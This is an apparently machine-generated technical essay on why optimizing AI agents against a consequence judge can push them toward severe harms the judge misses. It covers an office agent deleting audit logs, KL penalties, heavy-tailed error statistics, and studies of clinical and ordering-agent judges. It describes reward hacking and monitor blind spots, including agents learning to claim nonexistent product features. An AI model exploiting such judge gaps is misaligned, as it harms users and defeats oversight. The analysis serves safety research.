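# Heavy-tailed judge errors and optimization toward catastrophic actions the judge does not flag

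## How a policy is optimized against a judge of consequences

A consequence judge is a model, usually a language model, that predicts what would follow from an action and turns the prediction into a score. These scores are used to steer AI agents, programs in which a language model acts on a computer on its own. Developers either have the agent take the highest-scoring of several candidate actions or train it to take high-scoring actions more often. Both methods optimize for predicted consequences, which can differ from the real ones. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. In particular, if the judge overlooks certain severe harms, optimization may push the agent toward actions that cause them.

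### An office agent and its judge

Suppose an employee asks an agent that maintains a company's computers to free up space on an almost full shared drive. The agent proposes deleting a folder of old system logs. Before the deletion runs, a second language model reads the request, the state of the drive and the proposed action. It writes a prediction that the deletion will free forty gigabytes, no program will stop working, and the employee will carry on working. That prediction becomes a score of 9 out of 10. It does not include an auditor's request for the logs eight months later.

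The parts of such a judge already exist. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict what an agent will observe after it acts, in seven domains that include web search and software engineering. For example, the model has to work out from the array sizes in a Python script that running it will cause an out-of-memory error. The models in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) instead learn from executed outcomes to predict only the reward that an action will bring.

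The example of the deleted logs comes from *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a complete judge for agents that operate a computer. For each candidate action, a language model predicts the short-term outcome (what changes on the screen) and the long-term outcome (for instance, whether the action creates an obstacle that nobody can undo). The model then lists the written safety policies that the predicted outcome would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk number. An outcome that the model does not foresee, or that no written policy covers, adds nothing to that number.

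### Why score predictions instead of approval

An alternative is to ask people whether they like what the agent did. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, does roughly this. People compare responses, a reward model learns their preferences, and training raises the reward. But people judge the responses before the consequences arrive. Chen and colleagues watched an agent change a machine's system-wide Python version to get a project running. The change looked like a harmless upgrade, but it broke the package managers and services that depended on the old version.

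In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a customer's approval can differ from the outcome of a purchase. They tested a shopping assistant that could read the full feature lists of three products, which the customer could not. Llama-3.1-70B, a large open language model, played the customer. It rated the assistant either right after the conversation or after a simulation of the purchase's outcome, such as whether the television had 8K resolution. The researchers trained a smaller model on each kind of rating and computed the customer's true utility, which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that failed the requirement, and otherwise the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid.

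Training on immediate ratings drove satisfaction up to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and true utility down to −0.71. The assistant had learned to claim features that the products lacked. Training on ratings given in simulated hindsight produced lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher true utility (0.18). In a study with 200 human participants, true utility was 0.43 for the hindsight-trained assistant and −0.16 for the one trained on immediate ratings, and the regret rates were 0.23 and 0.64. True utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small assistant model served as its own simulator.

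Liang and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's independence from what the assistant says. The assistant can give a customer false hopes, but these do not affect the simulation, so it gains nothing by doing so. That reasoning works for an assistant that can only persuade. The office agent, however, chooses the action itself, and a simulator's mistakes differ from action to action, so the agent can gain by choosing actions the simulator gets wrong. Losses in the shop are also bounded, since the worst possible outcome is a −1 for the wrong television.

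Another reason to use predictions is that they can take less compute than execution. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained agents to do machine-learning research, where every candidate solution normally needs its own sandbox and GPU time. Replacing execution with a language model's prediction of the result cut training of their smaller agent from 883 to 269 GPU-hours. On competitions held out from training, the agent's average leaderboard percentile rose from 7.3 to 12.9, compared with 15.2 with real execution. So optimizing against predicted consequences can improve real ones, at least on average and in a domain where failure means a low leaderboard rank.

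### Score, value and error

A policy is the system being optimized, treated as a probability distribution over actions in each situation. The base policy is the policy before optimization. Each action has a judge score U, which optimization is meant to increase, and a true value V, which measures how good the action's consequences are, harms included. The judge error is X = U − V. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same split for learned rewards in general.

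Suppose losing the logs harms the company so much that deleting them has a true value of −91. The judge gave the deletion a score of 9, so the error is 9 − (−91) = 100. A missed harm, or unflagged harm, is a severe consequence that the judge neither predicts nor marks down, and it always produces a large positive X. A false alarm produces a negative X. It can make the agent pass up a good option, but optimization does not push the agent toward false alarms because they lower an action's score.

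Yang and colleagues further divide the error into noise, which averages out over repeated predictions, and bias, which does not. Missed harms will often be bias. If nothing in the judge's training or input connects old logs with audits, every repeated prediction will leave out the audit. Their convergence bound for training on predictions alone contains a term that grows with the square of the largest bias on any course of action, and further training does not remove this term. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits its size. Without that limit, an error of 100 on even one available action would leave the bound guaranteeing almost nothing.

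A judge will almost inevitably rank some policies differently from how they perform in the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a predictive model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the order is reversed in the real environment. It proves that on large sets of policies, essentially every imperfect model is exploitable, except for models that preserve the whole ranking and trivial cases in which all policies rank equally. The theorem does not establish how harmful such a reversal is, and the two policies may both perform acceptably.

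### Three ways to optimize

Give the office agent just two actions. Archiving is slower and frees less space, so it scores lower.

| Action | Base probability | Judge score U | True value V | Error X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move old projects to the archive | 0.99 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Delete the logs | 0.01 | 9 | −91 | 100 |

The simplest method is to discard every action that scores below a threshold t and sample from the rest in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy. Chen and colleagues use a similar rule, but set a maximum risk instead of a minimum score. Kwa and colleagues use the threshold as a mathematical model of optimization. With t = 5, both actions remain and the policy doesn't change. Raising t to 8 leaves only deletion, so the agent deletes the logs every time.

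Best-of-n draws n actions from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest judge score. Here it selects a deletion whenever at least one of the draws is a deletion. This happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 100.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The agent acts, the judge scores, and training makes high-scoring actions more probable. Left alone, it would push deletion toward certainty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this kind of exploitation as the reason for adding a penalty on distance from the base policy. The usual measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. With π for the optimized policy and π₀ for the base policy, training then maximizes

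E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) ).

The sum runs over all actions a. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how many times as likely an action is under the optimized policy as under the base policy. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over actions drawn from the optimized policy. It is measured in nats, and β sets the penalty per nat.

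Now let training raise deletion from 1% to 10%. The density ratio is 10 for deletion and 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.909 for archiving, so

KL = 0.10 · ln 10 + 0.90 · ln 0.909 ≈ 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats.

The mean judge score rises from 6.03 to 6.30. At β = 1, this gain of 0.27 exceeds the penalty of 0.144, so the change increases the objective even though the mean true value falls from 5.03 to −3.70.

The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each action's base probability by e^(U/β) and rescales so that the total is one. With β = 1 the agent deletes the logs 17% of the time, and with β = 10 only 1.3% of the time. The stronger penalty restrains this agent, but it also keeps the agent from learning much else from the judge. These probabilities depend on the three-point gap in score, not on the size of the harm, so they would stay the same even if losing the logs were ten times as harmful.

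*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that KL control limits how far a policy may move but does not correct errors in the score. It also notes that some recent large-scale training runs drop the KL penalty altogether. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that training programs estimate the KL divergence from samples because it cannot be computed exactly over all possible long texts. The paper shows that several common ways of building in the estimate push the policy in a direction that differs from the true gradient of the penalty, and that in one of them the push averages out to zero. Mathematical results about KL penalties describe the objective as written, which a given training program may not be optimizing.

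### Heavy and light tails

How much damage a judge's errors can do depends on how large they get and how quickly large ones become rare. The distribution of X over actions drawn from the base policy has a heavy upper tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, and a light one otherwise. Formally, Kwa and colleagues call a tail heavy if e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t.

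Three distributions illustrate the difference. The typical size of a value here is the median, so half of all values are larger. For the Gaussian, size means distance from the mean in either direction. The power law used here has a tail probability inversely proportional to the square of the size.

| Distribution | Tail | Chance of exceeding 10 times the typical value | Chance of exceeding 100 times |
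|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | heavy | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Exponential | light | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Gaussian | light | about 1 in 65 billion | about 1 in 10⁹⁹⁰ |

The power law and the exponential are still similar at ten times the typical value, but they differ greatly further out. The level that one draw in ten thousand exceeds is about 6 times the typical value for the Gaussian, 13 times for the exponential and 71 times for the power law. The worst error in a search through ten thousand actions can therefore depend heavily on the tail, even if the typical error is the same.

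A finite set of actions cannot produce a heavy tail in the strict sense, because its values have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits them well over the range they cover. This looser definition is the relevant one for agents that write texts and commands of limited length, whose possible actions are therefore finite.

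### The argument in steps

With these terms, the case against optimizing hard for a consequence judge runs as follows.

1. The judge misses some severe harms. For certain actions it predicts nothing bad, and the score carries no deduction.
2. Severe harms differ enormously in size, so the misses give the judge error X a heavy upper tail under the base policy.
3. Optimization for U raises the probability of these actions, because an action whose harm goes unflagged keeps the full score for its benefits.
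4. The usual KL penalty does not stop this, because a policy can gain a great deal of score from rare actions while its KL divergence from the base policy stays small.

How often judges miss harms is an empirical question. Step 3 requires the judge to miss a harm and also to score the harmful action above the harmless ones. Deleting the logs outscored the harmless actions because it was a shortcut. Shortcuts plausibly often combine a visible benefit with a hidden harm, but the definitions don't guarantee this.

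Kwa and colleagues proved a theorem that supports step 4 when the score U has a heavy tail under the base policy. In that case, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the base policy. The paper calls the result catastrophic Goodhart when such a policy has no more true value than the base policy. Step 2 puts the heavy tail in the error X instead, and a heavy tail of missed harms does not by itself meet the theorem's condition. In the office example, U never goes above 9, and the error of 100 comes almost entirely from the true value.

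## How missed harms give the judge's error a heavy tail

Deleting the logs produced a judge error of 100 because losing them did 100 points of harm. When the judge misses a harm completely, its error is as large as the harm. If a few harms are enormous, a few errors will be too, unless the judge hardly ever misses the enormous ones.

### From harm to error

Write the true value of an action as V = B − H, where B is its benefit and H its harm, which is never negative. Suppose the judge gets the benefit right and either predicts the harm in full or misses it completely. If it predicts the harm, then U = B − H and the error is zero. If it misses the harm, then U = B and the error is X = B − (B − H) = H. So an error above t requires both a harm above t and a miss. For a judge that misses a fixed share m of severe harms, whatever their size,

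P(X > t) = m · P(H > t).

The factor m lowers the curve without changing how fast it falls, so if the harm has a heavy tail, the error has one too. A judge with a tenth as many misses makes large errors a tenth as often, but the tail of its errors is just as heavy. If the judge also makes mistakes about the benefit, the equation is only approximate, but it stays accurate for large t as long as those mistakes have a much lighter tail than the harm.

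A judge can also detect a harm but underestimate it. Suppose it always predicts 90% of the harm, so that its error is X = H/10. An error above t then requires a harm above 10t. Under a power law with P(H > h) = h^−α, a harm above 10t is 10^−α times as likely as one above t. With α = 1.5, underestimating every harm by a tenth gives the same tail of errors as missing 3.2% of harms completely.

Suppose P(H > h) = h^−1.5 for h of at least 1, and m is 3%. Every action does at least one unit of harm, perhaps a few seconds of an employee's time. The chance of a harm above 1,000 is 1,000^−1.5, or about 3 in 100,000. The average harm is 3, and harms above h contribute 3/√h to it, so those above 1,000 account for 1/√1,000, or about 3%, of all expected harm. The judge misses roughly one harm above 1,000 per million actions.

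A test of ordinary size, say 10,000 actions, would probably not reveal the heavy tail. The judge would miss about 300 harms, and the largest of them would have an even chance of being below 57. The chance of even one missed harm above 1,000 would be less than 1%. Yet missed harms above 57 account for 13% of the expected missed harm.

### If the judge misses fewer of the severe harms

Judges may well be better at noticing severe harms. Wiping a customer database is a more obvious danger than slowing down a printer. Let m(h) be the share of harms of size h that the judge misses, and f the probability density of H. Then

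P(X > t) = ∫ m(h) · f(h) dh, integrated from t to infinity.

If the harm follows a power law with exponent α and the miss rate falls as m(h) = c · h^−γ, the integral equals c · α/(α + γ) · t^−(α+γ). The error still follows a power law, with an exponent larger by γ. In the worked example, starting from a 3% miss rate at h = 1, this gives:

| Miss rate at severity h | Exponent of the error | Chance of an error above 10 | Chance of an error above 1,000 |
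|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 3% / √h | 2 | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 44 million |
| 3% / h | 2.5 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| 3%, halving with each added unit of harm | none (light tail) | 1 in 3.3 million | about 1 in 10³⁰⁹ |

The tail is light only if the miss rate falls at least exponentially with severity. Even a rate proportional to e^(−√h) leaves it heavy. An exponential fall is hard to achieve, since the judge in the last row would have to miss a harm of 100 less than once in 10³¹ cases. Suppose one severe harm in a thousand depends on facts absent from the judge's input and training, like the auditor's request for the logs. Then, unless it flags every action, the judge cannot get its miss rate below 0.1% at any severity, and the first formula applies with m = 0.001.

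Experience with nuclear power gives some reason to doubt that misses become rare quickly. Engineers there use probabilistic safety analysis, in which they list failure scenarios and assign each a probability and a damage, much as a consequence judge does. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that statistical studies of past accidents have almost universally found that this method dramatically underestimates the risk. The method is particularly weak on cascades of failures. Specialists reply that the method is sound, but that its applications often cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. This defence does little to help a consequence judge, because a harm outside the scope of its predictions is a missed harm.

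### Unbounded and bounded scores

Some judges predict a quantity without a fixed limit, such as money or lives. Suppose an agent sells earthquake insurance and the judge scores each contract by its predicted profit. If the judge overlooks an earthquake, the score is the premium and the error is the payout. Both grow with the insured sum, so if insured sums follow a power law, the score and the error both have heavy tails. The score's upper tail is heavy only because the predicted benefits, here the premiums, are heavy-tailed, since missing the payout does not raise the score above the premium.

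Other judges give a score from 0 to 10, while the harm has no such limit. Since X = U − V, the error lies between −V and 10 − V. If the benefits are bounded too, the tail of the error is the tail of the harm, shifted by at most a few points. This is true even of a judge that misses nothing. If it correctly gives a 0 to an action with a true value of −1,000, the error is still 1,000. That error is not dangerous in itself, because optimization selects against actions that score 0. The dangerous errors occur at high scores, where the judge has missed the harm. Their frequency is at most about m · P(H > t), since not every missed harm comes with a large benefit.

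Scores between 0 and 10 always have a finite mean and variance, and a histogram of them doesn't show how large the harm behind a 9 is. Kwa and colleagues note that a score can be light-tailed even when both the error and the true value are heavy-tailed. They consider this unusual, so they treat light-tailed scores from reward models as a strong sign of light-tailed error. But when the score is bounded and the harms are heavy-tailed, the error must be heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues also point out that a bound can misspecify the objective. For example, if developers clip a stock-trading agent's profits to a fixed interval, the agent has no incentive to take huge losses into account.

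The International Nuclear Event Scale is a real example of a bounded score. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Wheatley and colleagues compared the levels with financial damage, although the scale is officially about radiation and safety. On their fitted line, the 2011 Fukushima disaster would need a level of 10.6. Its damage was about 35 times what the line gives for level 7, the maximum.

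### How heavy-tailed real losses are

A power law with a smaller exponent α has a heavier tail. Its variance is infinite when α is 2 or below. When α is 1 or below, its mean is also infinite, so the sample average does not converge as the sample grows.

Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, estimated exponents for five US electricity utilities from 6 to 17 years of outage records. Bundi (2026), in *Pricing the DeFi Tail*, did the same for 1,075 losses from theft, fraud and technical failure in decentralized finance, where programs instead of banks hold and lend cryptocurrency deposits. The losses totalled $9.45 billion. Bundi estimates 1/α, and a light tail is possible if the interval for that estimate reaches zero. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, measured data breaches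 by the number of personal records lost. The figures for banks cover losses from failed processes, people and systems, and come from a review by Chen and Wang (2024), *Infinite-mean models in risk management*.

| Loss | Exponent α | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts, utility with the heaviest tail | 0.73 | 95% interval 0.65 to 0.82 | Ahmad and Dobson |
| Blackouts, utility with the lightest tail | 1.47 | 95% interval 1.3 to 1.6 | Ahmad and Dobson |
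| Nuclear accidents since 1980 | 0.55 | standard error 0.15 | Wheatley and colleagues |
| Cryptocurrency bridges (transfers between blockchains) | 0.53 | 95% interval 0.31 to 1.7 | Bundi |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | 1.39 | 95% interval 0.87 to 5.6 | Bundi |
| Cryptocurrency lending | 1.33 | 0.67 or more; light tail possible | Bundi |
| Banks, eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 | two lines significantly below 1 | Chen and Wang |
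| Records lost per data breach | 0.7 | ± 0.1 | Maillart and Sornette |

All these central estimates are below the 1.5 of the worked example, so the example is not extreme. But a few events can determine an estimated exponent. Removing the largest loss raises the estimate for cryptocurrency lending from 1.3 to 2.9. For nuclear accidents costing over $10 million, *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) estimates exponents from 0.49 to 0.76 at three thresholds and finds that the mean is very likely infinite.

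The shape of the tail is uncertain too. In all seven of Bundi's sectors, a lognormal distribution fits the large losses about as well as a power law. A lognormal tail is also heavy by the formal definition, though its mean and variance are finite. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims to count the organizations affected by the same cyber event. Events ten times as large were 5 to 7 times rarer, which corresponds to an exponent between 0.70 and 0.85. However, the data could not rule out a power law with an exponential cut-off, which has a light tail by the formal definition.

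Accidents with IT systems are probably the closest match to an office agent's mistakes. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, list 57 losses from errors in maintaining, upgrading or operating such systems. The median loss was $0.82 million and the mean was $18.8 million. For 39 errors in processing orders and similar data, the median was $2.6 million and the mean was $86.4 million. They mostly estimate tail exponents below 1 for cyber losses. But only about 3% of the events in their database had the loss and company data they needed, and that sample may overrepresent large losses.

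None of these datasets covers AI agents acting under a base policy. Most of an agent's actions do no harm. If one in a thousand causes an incident, and the incidents resemble these losses, the harm per action keeps the same exponent, because the factor of 1/1,000 again only lowers the curve. That resemblance is an assumption, and the exponent depends on the domain. Chen and Wang deliberately collected cases with infinite means, and they note that returns on financial assets typically have a finite mean, with only the fourth or fifth moment infinite.

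### The objection from physical limits

Every real harm has a maximum, so its mean is finite and its tail can at most be effectively heavy. The office agent, for example, cannot delete more files than the company has. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) give other examples in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, such as that a firm cannot lose more than its capitalization and a war cannot kill more people than are alive.

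But a distant maximum makes almost no difference to smaller harms. If no harm in the worked example can exceed one million, the chance of a harm above 1,000 falls by less than 0.01%. The share of expected harm that these harms carry goes from 3.2% to 3.1%. Taleb and Cirillo turn this near-equality into a method. They convert a loss Y between a minimum L and a maximum M into

Z = L − M · ln( (M − Y) / (M − L) ),

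which has no upper limit. When L is small, Z exceeds Y by only about 5% at a tenth of the maximum, and by less below that. Statisticians can fit a power law to Z and convert back, which yields a finite mean for Y even where the raw data suggest an infinite one. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the method to deaths in pandemics, which the world's population limits.

A finite mean can still be practically impossible to estimate. Ahmad and Dobson took a month-long blackout of a utility's entire network as the largest possible event. With a power law up to that limit, the standard error of the estimated mean cost was larger than the mean for four of the five utilities and 66% of the mean for the fifth. A developer who estimates a judge's average error from a sample of incidents faces the same difficulty if the errors have a similar tail.

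Limits on the size of a loss matter when the exponent is below 1, because the largest possible losses then dominate the mean. Bundi calculated the yearly loss that cryptocurrency bridges would exceed in one year out of a thousand. If single losses have no limit, it was 673 times all the money the bridges hold, but if no loss can exceed the holdings of the largest bridge, it was 32.5% of that money. The office agent's limit depends on its permissions. If it can delete only temporary files, the worst harm may be close to the ordinary ones, and the heavy tail disappears in practice. If it can delete anything on the company's servers, the limit is far beyond any harm a test is likely to contain.

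## What has been measured about judges' errors

The tail of a judge's error depends on how common harms of each size are and on the share m(h) of them that the judge misses. The loss data above cover only how common the harms are. To measure m(h), researchers have to test whether a judge flags harmful actions of known severity. They have begun to run such tests on judges of AI agents, but so far with few severe cases.

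### Planted errors in patient records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tests language models as judges of AI agents that read patient records and order drugs, tests and referrals. Most of the tasks come from MedAgentBench, a benchmark with a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri took 193 action sequences that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and made 416 copies with one planted error each. There are eight types of error: the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, a wrong unit, an ignored lab result, a skipped lab check, a misreported value, an order that the agent reports but never sends, and a wrong code for a drug, test or referral. Fixed rules, which no clinician reviewed, assign each error to one of four levels of potential harm, the highest of which covers permanent harm, life-sustaining intervention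 or death. Six open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters then judged the faulty and the clean sequences separately.

The clean sequences matter because without them, a judge that flags everything would appear to make no errors. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), whose method Ghafouri follows, one such judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged every correct run of a simulated support agent, while a judge with 14 billion parameters flagged none of them.

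Ghafouri also varied how much the judges could see. The table gives averages over the six judges when they were told to check each step. Its last column covers errors that leave the agent's final answer unchanged, and shows how much more often the judges flagged a faulty sequence than its clean original.

| What the judge sees | Top-severity errors missed | Clean sequences flagged | Extra flags due to the error |
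|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 21% | 54% | −1 point |
| The same, plus the agent's actions | 0% | 39% | 46 points |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 3% | 7% | 81 points |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 6% | 6% | 81 points |

Other instructions changed the results only moderately. When Ghafouri asked for an overall assessment instead, the judges missed 11% of top-severity errors when they saw only the final answer, none when they also saw the actions, and 8% when they saw everything. Their false-alarm rates were 56%, 44% and 8%, respectively. When they used a clinical safety checklist and saw everything, they missed 3% of the top-severity errors and raised false alarms on 6% of the clean sequences.

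Judges that saw only the final answer still flagged at least 79% of the top-severity errors. But none of these errors changed the answer, so the judges read the same text as for the clean originals and cannot have reacted to the error. Such flags lower the scores of both the harmful action and its harmless alternative, which gives a policy no reason to prefer the harmless one. False alarms fell below 10% only when the judges saw the record system's responses, such as a lab result that a dose depends on. Even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings wrong when errors are rare. If 1% of sequences were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be right.

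With everything visible, the judges missed 6% of the top-severity errors and about 16% of all errors. Relative to the clean originals, detection was 16 percentage points better at the top severity level than at the lower three (95% interval 7 to 24). This is some evidence that misses become rarer as harm grows, but most of the top-severity errors are overdoses, and the judges detect wrong doses relatively well anyway.

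Suppose, for illustration, top-severity errors do ten times as much harm as the others. A power law through the two miss rates would then fall with an exponent γ a little under one half. In the worked example, this would raise the error's exponent from 1.5 to almost 2, and the tail would still be heavy. Two levels of severity are too few to tell a power-law fall from the exponential fall that a light tail requires.

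A majority vote of the judges detected 87% of all planted errors, and the rule-based checker, which uses the full patient record, detected 71%. Together they detected 97%. For seven of the eight error types, either the vote or the checker caught every case, so the misses were all misreported values. The checker could not raise false alarms in this test, because Ghafouri had discarded any clean sequence that failed it. Its rules also cover most of the planted error types, so the 97% applies to errors that somebody foresaw. Adding judges helped less than adding the checker, and all six combined were only slightly better than the best single judge at telling faulty from clean sequences, because their mistakes largely overlapped.

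### What twelve severe cases can show

Only 12 of the 416 errors are at the top level: nine overdoses, two ignored lab results and one wrong code. When the judges could see everything and were told to check each step, five of the six missed none of these 12. The sixth, MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine overdoses.

For the five judges without a miss, Ghafouri reports a 95% interval from 0% to 0%. That interval comes from resampling the observed cases, and resampling cases without a miss can never produce one. A more informative limit comes from the miss rates that would make a perfect record unlikely. A judge that misses each severe error with probability p catches n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

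p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 22% for n = 12. A judge that misses one top-severity error in five would have had a perfect record in this test about 7% of the time. The real limit is probably higher still, since nine similar overdoses contain less information than nine independent cases. Averaging over six judges doesn't add cases either, because they all judged the same 12 errors.

A judge has to catch 299 severe errors in a row to bring the limit down to 1%, and 2,995 to bring it down to 0.1%. In the worked example, about 3 in 100,000 actions do more than 1,000 units of harm, so collecting 299 of these in ordinary operation would take about 9.5 million actions.

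Planting errors avoids the wait for harm to appear, but researchers can plant only errors they have thought of. They would probably overlook an auditor asking for deleted logs eight months later, for much the same reasons the judge does. Miss rates for planted errors may therefore understate how often judges miss the harms that are hardest to foresee.

### A judge of an ordering agent

People who read transcripts can find errors that nobody planted. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared human review with the built-in judge of an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The company uses the agent in production, but the conversations in the study came from a program that generates test scenarios. In one batch, reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the judge had caught two of them, a miss rate of 78% (95% interval 45% to 94%). In a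 batch of 100 conversations, the judge caught none of the 23 defects that reviewers confirmed.

The check did best on defects visible in a single reply, such as a made-up statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It did worst on defects visible only by comparing several turns, such as the agent putting items in the cart that the customer had not ordered, placing orders without a clear confirmation, or losing track of which offer the customer was accepting. In one scenario, the customer reports a dairy allergy after filling the cart and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway, and the judge categorized this case as "brand voice".

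In most of the misses, the language model behind the judge had detected the problem. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote down a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the cart or the confirmation step. But it could score only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization, and it recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The pass/fail check did not use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

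Ghafouri found something similar in a review of 40 "safe" verdicts. In nine of them, the judge noted in its explanation that the agent's reported value contradicted the patient record. A harm that appears in the explanation but doesn't lower the score has the same effect on a policy in training as one the judge failed to detect. It should be easier to fix, though, because the explanation already contains the needed information.

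The miss rates of 78% and 100% therefore describe the whole checking system, and the language model alone would have missed fewer defects. The test program also generated unusually many of the multi-turn problems that the check handles worst. But the human reviewers missed defects too. Two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations; one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, but only 8 conversations were flagged by both. Zhang and colleagues do not give a miss rate by severity, and most of the defects would do a customer little harm.

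Their results do show why a judge that flags nothing is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. The usual correction for an imperfect test is

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the share of defects that the judge flags and specificity is the share of clean cases that it leaves alone. If a judge catches 20% of defects and raises no false alarms, a flag rate of 10% means that half of all cases are defective. If the flag rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, however many defects there are.

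### Predictions against real outcomes

The judges in these studies decide whether an agent acted wrongly, whereas a consequence judge has to predict what an action leads to. No published study appears to have scored a language model's predictions of the severe consequences of an agent's actions against what then happened. The nearest evidence comes from forecasts of events that do not depend on an agent's choice.

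In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), GPT-4o predicted no escalation of conflict in any of 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model given eleven numbers about the preceding period predicted all five, but it also raised about 17 false alarms. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters made the opposite error on conflicts with little coverage, predicting escalation every time. With only five escalations to test on, GPT-4o's true miss rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

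However, more capable models sometimes make worse forecasts. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested about 30 models on forecasting quantities that grow faster and faster and may then turn around, such as measles cases, house prices in a bubble and consumer prices in hyperinflation. The more capable models did worse at long range, mainly because they set their high-end estimates too high. For the Brazilian hyperinflation of the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times the eventual value.

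The effect of such an error on a judge depends on the quantity being forecast. Overestimating measles cases causes a false alarm, but an overestimate of the profit from buying a house raises the judge's score for the purchase and belongs to the upper tail of X. The way forecasts are scored can also hide the problem. When Merrill and colleagues scored only whether a value would pass a given threshold, the more capable models no longer did worse, and on simulated strategy games they did better.

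*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports much better results for estimates of cyber risk. On three benchmarks, the estimates of two frontier models correlated with the true values at 0.91 to 0.98. But the models were estimating the success rates of AI agents on security tasks, which is very different from predicting the damage of an attack. For two of the benchmarks, they also had the results of all the other agents.

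### How to estimate a tail

Another approach is to examine the distribution of the scores instead of individual misses. The Hill estimator measures how far the largest values in a sample spread out. Take the k largest, x₁ to xₖ in descending order, and the next one down, xₖ₊₁. The estimate is

1/α̂ = (1/k) · Σ ln( xᵢ / xₖ₊₁ ), summed from i = 1 to k.

This works because, for a power law with exponent α, the logarithms of these ratios average 1/α wherever the threshold lies. Suppose the three largest losses are 80, 40 and 20, and the next is 10. The logarithms of their ratios to 10 are 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69, with a mean of 1.39, so α̂ = 1/1.39 = 0.72.

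Three values are far too few, since the standard error of 1/α̂ is roughly the estimate divided by √k. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) warns of high variance in samples of fewer than 50. But a large k brings in ordinary values that do not follow the power law. Statisticians therefore compute the estimate for many values of k and look for a range where it stays level. With a light tail there is no such range, and the estimate tends towards zero as the threshold rises.

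The estimate also depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to each of the four losses raises α̂ from 0.72 to 1.06, although the tail is the same. Rewards from a typical reward model, unlike money, have no natural zero.

A useful second check is a quantile plot, which plots the sorted data against the values that a reference distribution would produce at the same ranks. The points form a straight line if the distribution fits. With an exponential reference, the points curve upward if the data have a heavy upper tail and flatten if the tail is lighter than exponential.

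### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues used both methods on two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia-1.4B and the larger Starling-7B-alpha. They collected rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They also had Starling score 16,000 texts that the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat generated.

Pythia's rewards for random sequences and Starling's rewards for the generated texts were close to normally distributed, so their tails were light. Starling's rewards for random sequences were less clear, because the exponential plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate for these rewards was about 0.20 at the highest values. If this is an estimate of 1/α, the exponent α would be about 5, which means a much lighter tail than the central estimate for any of the losses in the earlier table. The generated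 texts are also a more relevant test than random sequences, because they resemble what a real base policy writes.

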